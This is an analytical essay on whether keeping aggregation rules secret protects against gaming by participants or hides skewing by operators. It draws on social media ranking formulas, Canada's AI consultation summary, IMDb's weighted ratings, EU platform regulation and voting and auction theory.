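# Secrecy in preference aggregation: protection against gaming and cover for the operator

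## Two kinds of manipulation that one secret can hide

Preference aggregation combines many people's wishes or judgements into a single result. An election does this with ballots. Software now does it with clicks, ratings and free text, and can produce a ranking of posts, a league table of products or a summary of public opinion. Any system that aggregates preferences is an aggregator. Its participants are the people whose input it counts and those whose posts, products or proposals it ranks. Its operator is the person or body that chooses it, runs it and can change it. The rule is the full procedure that turns raw inputs into the published result, including the weights on different inputs and the filters that discard some of them. Operators often keep part of the rule secret, and sometimes all of it.

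Social media feeds are the most familiar case. For each post that might appear, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it or ask to see less of it. The operator attaches a weight to each of these reactions, and the post's score is the weighted sum

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of reaction $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, which is negative for unwelcome reactions. The highest scores go to the top of the feed. Twitter, now X, published a formula of this kind in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* analysed. Nobody knowingly casts a vote in such a feed, but users' past behaviour is what the model learned its probabilities from.

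A leaderboard built from votes is closer to an election. On Chatbot Arena, a website that compares AI models, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical procedure then turns all the visitors' picks into a ranking.

Public consultations have recently become a third case. In October 2025 the Canadian industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public what a new national AI strategy should contain. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports over 11,300 participants and 64,600 responses to 26 questions. Four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sorted the submissions by theme and sentiment. Human reviewers then checked and refined the output, and the department drafted its summary partly from the models' text. The rule here consists of prompts,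 a list of themes, and somebody's decisions about which points come first in the report and which get only a brief mention, so it has no tidy formula.

### Gaming and skewing

Gaming is manipulation by participants, who shape their inputs to get a result the rule was not meant to give. A marketing firm might run a thousand accounts that like one another's posts. An AI company's staff might learn to recognise their own model's style and vote for it. A lobby group might have a language model write five hundred differently worded letters to a ministry. If the lobby instead persuaded five hundred real people to write, it would also change the inputs, but this would be ordinary persuasion because the consultation exists to hear those people. The two can look very much alike to the ministry.

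Skewing is manipulation by the operator, and it comes in two forms. The operator can break the declared rule, for instance by announcing that all valid votes count equally and then deleting some of them. It can also follow the declared rule exactly, having chosen that rule because of whom it favours. For example, a transport ministry that wants a road built might tell its language model to sort the public's letters under four kinds of benefit and one heading for "other concerns". Even if the model sorts every letter as instructed, the result favours the road.

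If an operator breaks its declared rule, a critic with the inputs and the rule could detect the discrepancy by rerunning the computation. Rerunning it would not show whether the operator chose the rule because of whom it benefits. Two operators could adopt the same weight, one to make the feed more useful and the other to help a business partner, and the computation would be identical. Evidence of the second motive has to come from elsewhere, such as internal messages, the alternatives the operator rejected, or when it made the decision.

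Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, makes much the same distinction under other names. "Manipulation" there means misreporting by voters. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, start from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With three or more candidates who could each win, a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences under any rule that picks a single winner and is not a dictatorship. They then ask how hard it is to find the right lie. For many common rules it is easy. The voter puts the favourite first, looks for any candidate who can go second without making the favourite lose, and fills the rest of the ballot the same way. Each step involves working out scores under the rule, so the voter must know the rule as well as everybody else's votes.

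Manipulation by the chair is called "control". In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) imagine a chairman who wants a losing candidate to win and can add, remove or divide up candidates or voters. They compare plurality voting, where the most first-place votes win, with Condorcet voting, which elects whoever would beat every rival one to one. Choosing which voters to remove is computationally easy under plurality, because each voter backs one candidate and the chairman only has to count who helps and who doesn't. The same task is hard in the worst case under Condorcet voting, because each voter affects every pairwise contest at once. When the chairman removes candidates instead, plurality is the harder of the two to control.

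The chairman in Bartholdi and colleagues' model knows every voter's preferences in advance. They call this assumption conservative and possibly unrealistic, which was fair for a committee or a town hall in 1987. It is much more realistic for the operator of a website, who has all the votes on a server before publishing anything. This knowledge is very useful to someone who wants to steer a result. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) studies a planner whose only tool is the order in which voters see the options. A planner who knows nothing about the voters' preferences cannot safely exploit that order, provided the voting rule meets two conditions about unanimous voters. If a poorly informed planner can manipulate a rule, a better informed one can too.

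Control and skewing do not match exactly. In the 1987 model, the chairman alters the electorate or the slate, then counts correctly under a voting scheme fixed beforehand. The model therefore covers neither miscounting nor the choice of voting scheme.

### What an operator can keep secret

An operator that calls its algorithm secret may be hiding the formula, its weights, the abuse filter (the part of the rule that discards or discounts inputs judged fake or coordinated), the raw inputs, or the log of changes to any of these. Hiding any of them withholds useful information from both people trying to game the system and its critics.

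| Hidden part | What a gamer is denied | What a critic is denied |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Which inputs count and how they combine, and so the means to work out the most useful false input | The means to recompute the result, or to judge whether the method is sensible |
| Weights | Where a given effort pays best | Which reactions, groups or topics the operator chose to favour |
| Abuse filter | What to avoid in order to pass as genuine | Whose input the operator threw out, and on what grounds |
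| Raw inputs | How many more votes would be enough, and which rival to attack | An independent count |
| Log of changes | Notice that an old trick has stopped working | Whether the rule changed after the operator saw where the result was heading |

The theoretical case that hiding the formula makes gaming harder is sound but limited. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (2019) shows that uncertainty about the method can be a barrier to manipulation, and distinguishes voters who lie only when lying is sure to help them from those who accept a safe or merely favourable bet. The work relied heavily on computer searches and left uncertainty about other people's votes to future research.

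Weights have their own row because readers can learn little from a published formula without them. In an invented example, one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a second has 4% and 3%. If a like has weight 1 and a reply weight 2, the first post wins by 0.12 to 0.10. If the reply weight rises to 10, the second wins by 0.34 to 0.20. Gamers who knew about the change would start provoking arguments instead of seeking likes, but if it were secret, critics could not tell that the operator had decided to reward arguments.

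Operators seem least willing to publish their abuse filters. X included the weights when it released its ranking code in August 2026, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that bad actors could not use them to get around the rules or create spam. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), one person's reading of that code, found that the prompts for a reply-spam classifier were missing for the same stated reason, though the code did show that the classifier skips government accounts and accounts with a high internal reputation score. Those prompts would certainly be useful to spammers, but also to a user who wants to know why their reply's score dropped to zero.

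The Canadian consultation shows what a critic can do with little more than the raw inputs. ISED published the full file of responses but not the prompts. The news outlet BetaKit searched the file for keywords, and its article *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. The official summary had given no such figures. Keyword counts are crude, since an entry complaining that privacy law scares off investment would count on both sides. They cannot establish what the right summary would have been, but they give the public a second result to compare with the official one.

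The recount could not explain the difference. The legal scholar Michael Geist (2026) observed that expert advisers disagreed about how to regulate AI and that those disagreements largely disappear in the government's summary. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, made a similar complaint, noting that outsiders could not see the prompts, the classification criteria, the thresholds or the procedures for human review. The disagreements might have disappeared because language models tend to smooth over differences, because a cautious official drafted the summary, or because a minister preferred it that way. Nobody outside the department can tell which explanation is right from the responses alone, and none of these critics produced evidence of deliberate skewing. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, credits the department with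 being open about its use of AI. ISED did not cite gaming as a reason for its silence. When BetaKit asked how the classification was weighted, the minister's office pointed to the summary and the data file and did not comment on the weighting.

The department did publish one number about its method: reviewers wanted at least 90% of responses sorted into the right category. That is a reasonable standard for a tool, but it allows one response in ten to be misfiled, and BetaKit's two totals were one percentage point apart. If the errors favored one theme, they could determine which came out ahead.

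Better accuracy figures would narrow this gap but not close it. Consult, a British government tool, generates a list of themes for each consultation question, then assigns responses to them. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability and health benefits, and the tool's assignments matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' matched one another's. This is good evidence about the sorting, but the official transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*, describes the tool's output as a first stage, to which civil servants add further analysis and wider context before a report appears. An operator with a preference could act on it at that later stage, even if the classifier were perfectly accurate.

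A rule published once, without a log of later changes, soon goes out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that platforms often adjust their weights. Twitter had already altered its published file by the time the analysis came out. In January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised monthly code releases with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Spammers could use such notes to decide when to change tactics, but outsiders could also use them to check whether a weight changed in the week before an election.

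### The same result from bots or from bias

Suppose a city asks its residents to choose between two designs for a public square. Design A gets 520 votes and design B gets 480. The city's abuse filter, whose workings are secret, discards 100 votes as coordinated, 80 of them for A and 20 for B. The city then announces that B has won by 460 to 440.

A construction firm that stood to build A may have bought the 80 accounts, and the filter caught them. Or the 80 may have been ordinary residents, and the official in charge of the poll used the filter to discard their votes because he or she preferred B. The subtraction and the announcement are identical in both cases, so a resident who reads the announcement can't tell whether the filter removed fraudulent votes or genuine ones.

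Publishing the original totals would reveal that the filter had reversed the outcome, but not whether the filter was honest. Residents could rule out chance, because a hundred votes discarded at random would include about 52 for A, and the 80 actually discarded is nearly six standard deviations above that. But an honest filter would also discard mostly one side's votes if somebody had been buying votes, since vote buyers buy for one side.

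A less dramatic possibility is that the filter rejects every account less than a month old, a common precaution, and that the campaign for A started late and brought in new users. If the official chose that cut-off knowing whom it would exclude, this is skewing of the second form, and a full recount under the declared rule would confirm 460 to 440. If the official didn't know, the cut-off was a mistake and nobody manipulated anything. The 80 might also be neighbours who all voted from the computers in one library, whom a filter could easily mistake for one person with 80 accounts.

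Fewer than 100 deletions are enough. A leads by 40, so B wins once the filter removes 41 more votes from A than from B. Removing 41 of A's votes and none of B's leaves B ahead 480 to 479 and discards about 4% of the poll. Deleting voters under plurality is the easy case in the 1987 work on control, and an operator who can see the tally knows exactly how many votes to delete.

Someone could tell these histories apart only by examining the 80 accounts, the test they failed, and the date the city adopted that test. If the city published all this, the next firm that wanted to buy votes would know which test its accounts had to pass.

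There are three main views on who should see the rule. The first is that participants are the greater threat, so the operator should keep the rule secret from everyone who might exploit it. The second is that the operator is the greater threat, because it acts on the public's behalf but has interests of its own, so the rule should be public. The third is that the operator should hide the rule from participants but show it to examiners (auditors, regulators, court experts or researchers).

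## The case that participants are the greater threat

A ratings website has one operator and perhaps millions of participants, many of whom it knows only by an email address. One person can open dozens of accounts and, if the operator closes them, open dozens more. The operator has a name, an office, customers who might leave and laws to obey. People who hold this view conclude that the aggregation rule needs protection from participants, who can cheat easily and repeatedly, and that the public can mostly trust the operator because courts and customers can punish it.

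Cheating doesn't always take many votes. Suppose a film has 200 honest votes averaging 6.0 out of 10. Fifty fake tens raise its plain average to 6.8. A film with 100,000 honest votes and the same average would need 25,000 fake tens for the same rise. Films with few votes are therefore easier to manipulate, whether by their makers or by people with a grudge. Follows, in *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score*, describes vote stuffing on IMDb, the online film database, as rife.

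Punishing the culprits is difficult. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky 2018), a law review article on how people manipulate automated decisions, points out that American law protects anonymous speech. A business that wants to sue over fake reviews must first persuade a court to unmask whoever wrote them, which makes fake reviews less risky for firms willing to use them. The article also cites a 2013 agreement in which 19 companies promised New York's attorney general to stop writing fake reviews and paid a little over $350,000 in total. That averages about $18,000 each, which might be too little to deter some firms.

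### How publishing a rule can spoil an input

Bambauer and Zarsky use the term "key characteristic" for something the operator wants to know but cannot observe directly, and so estimates from proxies. A health insurer, for example, might estimate fitness from the steps on a wearable tracker. A customer who straps the tracker to a dog is gaming, because the proxy changes and the key characteristic does not. Taking up running to please the insurer is not gaming, because the customer becomes fitter. In preference aggregation, the key characteristic is what people actually want or think, and the proxies are their votes, clicks and reviews.

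Publishing the rule for weighting votes can help people game it, as a hypothetical example shows. A ratings site counts a vote from an account with ten earlier reviews five times as heavily as a vote from a new account, because its regulars are usually genuine. A dealer in fake votes charges 10 cents for a vote from a new account and 20 cents for one from an account with ten reviews. A buyer who doesn't know the weights may well choose the cheaper votes, but one who has read the rule can work out that a dollar buys as much influence as 25 new-account votes if spent on the more expensive kind, compared with 10 if spent on the cheaper kind.

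Dealers would then prepare accounts with ten harmless reviews each, and such a record would no longer be good evidence that a voter is genuine. Honest regulars would lose influence whether or not the operator kept the extra weight. They would share their influence with the fakes if it did, and each of their votes would count for a fifth of what it did before if it didn't.

Bambauer and Zarsky describe gaming as a subsidy from people who don't game to people who do. Gaming takes information, time and money, so it tends to favour the wealthy and well educated. It also favours people with fewer scruples about lying. In the worst case, they argue, the output reflects little except willingness to game, which is worse than an arbitrary result. A lottery would at least give honest participants an equal chance.

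Operators have defences other than secrecy, but many burden honest participants. Bambauer and Zarsky list collecting more data on each person, changing the model frequently, and relying on facts that people can't easily alter, such as where they live. Relying on postcodes can shift errors onto people in poorer neighbourhoods. Frequent changes favour the best-funded gamers, who can afford to work out each new version. Requiring real names would remove many fake accounts but also exclude some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Secrecy seems to burden honest participants less, since nobody needs to know the weights to write an honest review.

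Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. That is plausible for a lender that looks at ten years of repayments, because the easiest way to build such a record is usually to repay one's debts. The argument is less convincing for a website that counts clicks, since a false click takes no more effort than a sincere one. Finding out how much disclosure helps people game a system in practice requires experiments.

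*The Algorithm Game* does not argue for secrecy, either. Bambauer and Zarsky decline to rank accuracy above other values, and they think gaming can be a legitimate way to resist being judged by a machine. More importantly for comparing the two threats, they assume throughout that the operator is estimating a proper characteristic by legal and ethical means. They mention companies that manipulate their own customers only to distinguish that conduct from the defensive tactics they study. Their analysis therefore explains why an honest operator might want secrecy, but not how the public could tell whether an operator is honest.

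### Why the abuse filter is the hardest part to publish

A restaurant owner who learns that a review site gives extra weight to comments about cleanliness can clean the kitchen, which benefits diners. But someone who runs fake accounts and learns how the site's abuse filter works can only make the accounts look more genuine. Most real reviewers pass the filter without knowing how it works, so publishing it would mainly help fake reviewers and the minority of real ones it wrongly rejects.

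Attackers could also run a copy of a published filter on their own computers and adjust their accounts until all of them passed, before casting any votes. With a secret filter, they have to experiment on the live site, where they may lose an account each time they fail. The operator can make these experiments less informative by waiting a few weeks before discounting any votes.

Bambauer and Zarsky give an example from American highway policing. One set of guidelines told officers to look for a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and an air freshener, since drug couriers often drive borrowed cars, avoid stopping and worry about the smell of the drugs. A gang that learned the list could add keys and throw away the bags. Ordinary drivers had no reason to study it, so a growing share of the drivers police stopped would be innocent. The police can't prevent this by keeping the list secret,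 because they must document and explain their grounds for suspicion.

Some defences work even when they are public. Bambauer and Zarsky note that Ripoff Report, a consumer complaints site, refuses to remove an unfavourable review even when the reviewer asks. Businesses that know this have less reason to bully reviewers into withdrawing, so the site gains from publicising the policy. Such a rule removes the reward for an attack, whereas a filter has to recognise the attack, and attackers can change how it looks.

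### IMDb's defence of its weighted ratings

IMDb publishes the votes on each film but uses a secret weighting to calculate the score at the top of the page. When the user AGH123 queried a rating, an employee replied that some people vote only to inflate or deflate a film's score. The employee said the site leaves their votes in the public breakdown but applies countermeasures to the weighted score.

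In September 2024, the film-maker VaDirector (2024) posted *The "weighting"* on IMDb's forum after their score dropped from 6.7 to 4.1 almost overnight. VaDirector had put the votes into a spreadsheet, deleted every 8, 9 and 10 and kept every 1, and still got no lower than 4.2. IMDb's staff replied that they could not disclose more about the method, so that it would stay effective "in combating attempted vote manipulation".

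The thread contains good evidence for IMDb's side. The film-maker admitted that friends and family had given the film too many tens, and that he or she had asked some of them to switch to lower scores to get around the weighting. The score briefly rose by 0.1. "If we knew what you penalized, we would not do that," the film-maker wrote. The film-maker meant this as an argument for openness, but someone who knew that the system penalised a burst of tens could ask the same friends to give eights, spread out over time.

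The spreadsheet is evidence for the other side. If the film-maker's sums were right, discarding enthusiastic votes could not alone have produced a 4.1, so IMDb must also have discounted some middling votes, given extra weight to low ones or mixed in some other figure. Any of these might be a sensible precaution, but the film-maker could not find out which IMDb had used, and ended up accusing IMDb itself of manipulating the votes. Nothing in the thread supports that accusation or rules it out.

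Another user, filmcritic, reported that a film's score had fallen from 6.9 to 5.4 when its 116th vote arrived. Under a plain average, one vote of 1 would have lowered the score by only about 0.05, so the weighting of earlier votes must have changed, perhaps because the system had just identified a group of them as suspicious. IMDb answered that its system defeats ballot stuffing, and cited the gap between weighted and plain averages as proof. The gap shows only that the weighting changes the score, since a badly calibrated filter or a dishonest operator would also produce one.

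Larger companies do much the same. According to Bambauer and Zarsky, Google and Yelp treat their ranking methods as trade secrets, partly to prevent gaming, and keep adjusting them to stay ahead of firms that sell better rankings. X's decision to withhold its spam prompts follows the same reasoning. A trade secret also protects a company from its competitors, so an operator that mentions only gaming may not be disclosing all its motives.

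### The European Union's compromise

European legislators accepted part of this argument. EU Regulation 2019/1150 covers search engines and platforms through which businesses sell to consumers. Article 5 requires both to disclose the main parameters that determine their rankings. Platforms must also explain why some parameters matter more than others, while search engines must state the parameters' relative importance and keep the description up to date. If a business can pay to influence its position, the operator must describe how and with what effect.

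The same article lets operators keep their algorithms secret, along with anything that would "with reasonable certainty" help someone to deceive or harm consumers through "the manipulation of search results". But under the preamble, commercial interests never justify refusing to disclose the main parameters, and the description must rest on actual data about how relevant they are. Main parameters can include demotion mechanisms, so a marketplace whose abuse filter has a large effect on its ranking would probably have to disclose that effect, though it could keep the signals that trigger the filter secret.

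"Reasonable certainty" is a fairly demanding standard, since almost any detail might help somebody cheat and that possibility alone is not enough. But the operator applies the standard first, so a seller who thinks the operator has withheld too much must argue about the effects of information the seller has never seen.

The regulation may not survive in its present form. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it, arguing that the newer Digital Services Act had made large parts of it redundant. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position would repeal only parts of the regulation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber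 reporting rules*. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which is expected in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.

### When reputation restrains the operator

The case for secrecy depends on the operator having good reasons to behave. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that review sites want to keep their scores accurate because consumers would otherwise stop relying on them. This is a reasonable claim about incentives, and a simple calculation shows what it requires. Let $G$ be what the operator would gain by skewing a result, $L$ what it would lose if customers found out, and $p$ the probability that they do. An operator that cares only about money will refrain when

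$$pL > G$$

Suppose a hotel chain offers a booking site $1 million to move its hotels up the ranking, and exposure would cost the site $20 million in lost business. The site should refuse if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 5%. This view relies on the risk of exposure to keep the operator honest, but the secrecy it recommends lowers that risk without making the bribe any smaller.

Reputation still protects against large distortions in ratings of things that customers try for themselves. A site that regularly sent people to terrible restaurants would lose them to a rival, if there was one. Small distortions are harder to detect. Suppose a site adds 0.3 stars to the restaurants that advertise with it, and a diner's enjoyment ordinarily varies by about one star from meal to meal. The diner would need nearly 90 meals at those restaurants to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at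 the usual 5% significance level. Most people would conclude that they had been unlucky. Investigators who pool many people's experience can do better, and outside researchers have tested Yelp's filter without seeing how it works.

The businesses in a ranking watch it more closely than consumers do, as the two IMDb complaints suggest, but they often can't afford to leave. A hotel that distrusts the largest booking site still needs the guests who use it. It can't always turn to the law either. Bambauer and Zarsky note that in the United States, free-speech and internet law have protected such sites from demands to reveal how they work, and in 2003 a federal court treated Google's page ranking as an expression of opinion.

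The EU regulation requires disclosure, rather than relying on reputation, where operators are most obviously tempted to favour themselves. According to its preamble, a platform that sells its own goods alongside other people's may have both the incentive and the ability to do so. Article 7 therefore requires operators to describe any such favouritism, including in ranking. The manipulation exemption applies only to Article 5, so an operator cannot use it to avoid disclosing that it promotes its own products. However, the preamble also says that nothing in the regulation should force operators to reveal the detailed workings of their rankings.

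Reputation offers the least protection when a public body summarises opinion. A diner can compare a rating with a meal, but a citizen who reads an official summary of 60,000 responses can't check it against their own experience of "what the public thinks", because they have none. There is usually no competing ministry running the same consultation. Voters can remove a government, but they judge it on taxes, hospitals and everything else at once, so a slightly slanted summary is unlikely to decide their vote.

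## The case that the operator is the greater threat

People who regard the operator as the greater threat emphasise that the operator can change the result for everybody by editing one number, whereas someone who runs fake accounts gains influence one vote at a time and may lose each account after using it. They also distrust the usual argument for secrecy, that it protects against gaming, because a dishonest operator would make the same argument.

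Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, build a legal test on this distrust. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), knows more than the principal does and wants something different. A car owner who can't tell whether the brakes needed replacing has this problem with a mechanic. Cofone and Strandburg treat organisations that design or use decision-making algorithms as agents of the public. People ordinarily see government departments this way, and Cofone and Strandburg extend the view to private firms in areas such as hiring, housing, education and credit, where the law already requires firms to respect public values such as non-discrimination. A website that ranks films has few such duties, so the argument applies less well to it than to a government department.

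### Why an operator might exaggerate the risk of gaming

The conflict of interest begins when the organisation designs its system. It may choose a cheap measure over a good one because other people are harmed by the mistakes. It may also work hardest to prevent the mistakes it would be blamed for. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a court system, which attracts criticism when a released defendant reoffends but very little when it detains somebody unnecessarily. A review site is in a similar position if its advertisers complain about every harsh review and its readers never learn which reviews it removed.

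Automating the decision doesn't remove the conflict. Amazon once used its own hiring records to train a program to screen job applicants. Those records reflected a history of favouring men, and the program put women at a disadvantage. Automation shifted discretion from individual managers to whoever chose the training data.

A second conflict arises over what to disclose. The organisation bears most of the downsides of disclosure, such as lawsuits, embarrassment and help to its competitors, while the public gets most of the benefits. Even an organisation that has done nothing wrong therefore has reason to publish less than the public would want.

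Cofone and Strandburg expect such organisations to overstate the risk of gaming in particular. People can use a published rule to cheat, but they can also use it to correct mistakes about themselves or to become better qualified. The organisation may gain little from these good uses and may even lose money, as when a benefits agency explains its criteria and receives more successful claims. An agency that wants secrecy so that it can keep cutting corners can also cite gaming in court as a more respectable reason.

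One of their examples is the algorithm that matches New York City children to schools, a preference aggregator that uses priority rules and random lottery numbers as well as families' choices. Officials have defended keeping details from parents by citing trade secrecy and the risk of gaming. A family can't change its random number, so explaining how the numbers work would not help it get a better one, though it might affect which schools the family thinks are worth listing.

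Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret rule that people could game if they knew it is sometimes the best available, because a more robust one would cost too much. But they object to letting the organisation that benefits from secrecy decide when that is the case.

### A test based on errors

Cofone and Strandburg would require organisations to begin by publishing how favourable decisions are distributed across social groups, along with an "error profile" that gives the rates of false positives (undeserved favourable decisions) and false negatives (undeserved unfavourable decisions). A cheat could not learn from either what to change. The pattern of errors then determines how seriously to take an objection to further disclosure.

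| Pattern of errors | What it suggests about the design | Weight to give a warning about gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind, in every group | The designer probably served the public | Little, because accurate measures are usually hard to game, unless the operator can show that this one is fragile |
| Many errors of both kinds | Neglect or self-interest is likely | Almost none, because there is little accuracy to protect |
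| A moderate number, balanced and similar across groups | Either neglect or a sensible economy | Some, if the operator explains why people would cheat rather than correct mistakes |
| A moderate number, but lopsided or worse for one group | Self-interest is likely unless the operator can justify the pattern | Little until it does |

In the last case the law would presume in favour of disclosure, and the operator could try to rebut the presumption. Some lopsided patterns are easy to justify. Criminal courts, for example, acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones, and most of the public approves. Looking at each group separately matters because an average can hide large differences between groups. A system that is right 90% of the time overall might be right 97% of the time for one group and 65% for another.

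The profile can also show that an agency's excuse for secrecy is inconsistent with its conduct. If its system already approves many undeserving applicants and the agency has done little about it, its fear that disclosure would let in a few more is hard to believe. The same fear is also hard to believe from an organisation that has never measured its errors.

Cofone and Strandburg designed the test for decisions about individuals, each of which has a right answer at least in principle. An abuse filter makes decisions of this kind, since each account either belongs to a genuine voter or does not. In the invented poll about a public square, the city's filter rejected 15% of the votes for design A but only 4% of those for design B. That difference would justify demanding an explanation. The city could then invite a random sample of the rejected voters to bring proof of address to the town hall.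 If most of them came, the filter would have been discarding genuine votes. If hardly any did, vote-buying would seem much more likely.

The test works less well for weights. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a voter's second choice should count half as much as the first, and there are no false positives to count. The test can therefore reveal a bad filter or classifier, but an operator could pass it and still choose the rule that favours its friends.

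### How one weight can decide the winner

A small election shows how much power this leaves. Nine voters rank three candidates. Four prefer A to B to C, three prefer C to B to A, and two prefer B to C to A. A first place earns 1 point, a second place earns $w$ points, where $w$ is between 0 and 1, and a third place earns nothing. The scores are

$$A = 4, \qquad B = 2 + 7w, \qquad C = 3 + 2w$$

B has two first places but seven second places, so it benefits most from a high $w$. It overtakes A once $w$ exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29).

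| $w$ | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | A, C, B |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.5 | A, B, C |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.8 | 3.8 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | B, C, A |

An operator who sets $w$ in secret after seeing the ballots can make either A or B the winner, though no value of $w$ elects C. The operator can defend either choice without miscounting votes or adopting a strange rule. Setting $w$ at 0 elects A by plurality voting, which most people know. Setting it at 0.5 elects B by the Borda count, which mathematicians have studied since the eighteenth century, and B would also beat either rival in a two-way vote.

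The same election shows why an honest operator might want to hide $w$. If $w$ is 0.3, B wins by 4.1 to A's 4. One of A's supporters can make A win by falsely ranking B last, which leaves A on 4, C on 3.9 and B on 3.8. But if $w$ is 0.4, one such lie isn't enough to stop B, and two of them elect C, whom A's supporters like least. Lying is therefore risky for a voter who doesn't know $w$. Secrecy deters gaming here, but the voter's manipulation works only for some weights and only if exactly one voter tries it, while the operator's always works.

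The mathematician Donald Saari has worked out how far this can go. In Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, he considers rules that award a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot, with never more points for a lower place than for a higher one. With $n$ candidates, changing the points can produce as many as

$$n! - (n-1)!$$

different rankings without ties from one set of ballots. For three candidates this is 6 − 2 = 4, and the nine ballots above produce all four. For ten candidates it is 3,265,920. With four or more candidates, there are sets of ballots for which every candidate comes first under some choice of points and last under another.

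In *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, Anderson, Camara and Pike (2019) prove the same limit by a different method and give an example with 38 voters and four candidates. One candidate is nobody's first choice but the second choice of 31 voters. This candidate wins under the Borda count and comes last under plurality.

These are extreme cases, and most sets of ballots give an operator less freedom. Saari also reports a calculation, made with Tataru, that in a large electorate evenly divided among the possible rankings of three candidates, there is a 69% chance that different points would produce different results. This figure is for close contests, and a candidate whom almost everybody ranks first will win under nearly any reasonable points. An operator therefore has the most power when opinion is divided, which is also when people care most about the result. A social media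 feed has many weights, so its operator has more to adjust than a single $w$.

### Cheating that no single participant can detect

In the cases so far, the operator chose a convenient rule and then followed it. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study when an auctioneer would break a rule it had announced if it communicates with each bidder in private, as happens with telephone and internet bids.

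In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This encourages bidders to bid what the object is worth to them, because their own bids affect whether they win but not what they pay. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60. But the auctioneer can tell the winner that somebody else bid 95 and collect an extra 35. The winner sees nothing wrong, since a rival might well have bid 95, and the loser learns only that somebody else won.

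Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules "safe" if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. Let $o_i$ stand for what bidder $i$ observes, $S_0$ for the auctioneer's promised conduct, $\hat{S}_0$ for the actual conduct, $S_N$ for the bidders' strategies and $\theta_N$ for what the object is worth to each of them. The departure is safe if, for every bidder $i$ and every possible $\theta_N$, there are some values $\hat{\theta}_{-i}$ for the other bidders such that

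$$o_i(\hat{S}_0, S_N, \theta_N) = o_i\big(S_0, S_N, (\theta_i, \hat{\theta}_{-i})\big)$$

An auction is credible if the auctioneer expects to do at least as well by following the rules as by any safe departure from them, meaning one that leaves each bidder with an innocent explanation for what they see. The second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, is not credible. For example, the auctioneer can invent a losing bid of 95 to raise the price, and the winner can't tell it from the bid of a real rival who values the object at 95. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer the full amount of his postal bids on every lot.

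A first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, is credible. The auctioneer gains nothing by inventing a rival bid, because the winner already knows the price. But bidders no longer have reason to bid their true value. Someone who values the object at 100 will bid less and try to guess how much less is safe.

An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, keeps both the bidders and the auctioneer honest. Suppose two bidders each have a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and one drops out at 60. The auctioneer could pretend that bidding was continuing and push the price to 70, but doesn't know how high the remaining bidder will go. The chance that this bidder quits before 70, leaving the item unsold, is one in four. Pushing to 70 would therefore bring in 52.5 on average, so the auctioneer does better by stopping and taking a certain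 60. Cheating was safe in the sealed auction because the auctioneer had already seen the bid of 100.

| Auction | Static: each bidder acts once | Strategy-proof: honest bidding is always best | Credible: the auctioneer gains nothing by cheating undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sealed second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Under Akbarpour and Li's trilemma, an auction that maximises expected revenue can have any two of these properties but not all three. The result assumes that each bidder knows their own value for the object, and that these values are independent draws from one well-behaved distribution. It also assumes that only the winner pays, and that the auctioneer cares about revenue and speaks to each bidder privately. If all the bidders announced their bids publicly and simultaneously, the auctioneer could not misreport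 them and the problem would disappear. Some cryptographic methods avoid the trilemma by preventing the auctioneer from inventing bids.

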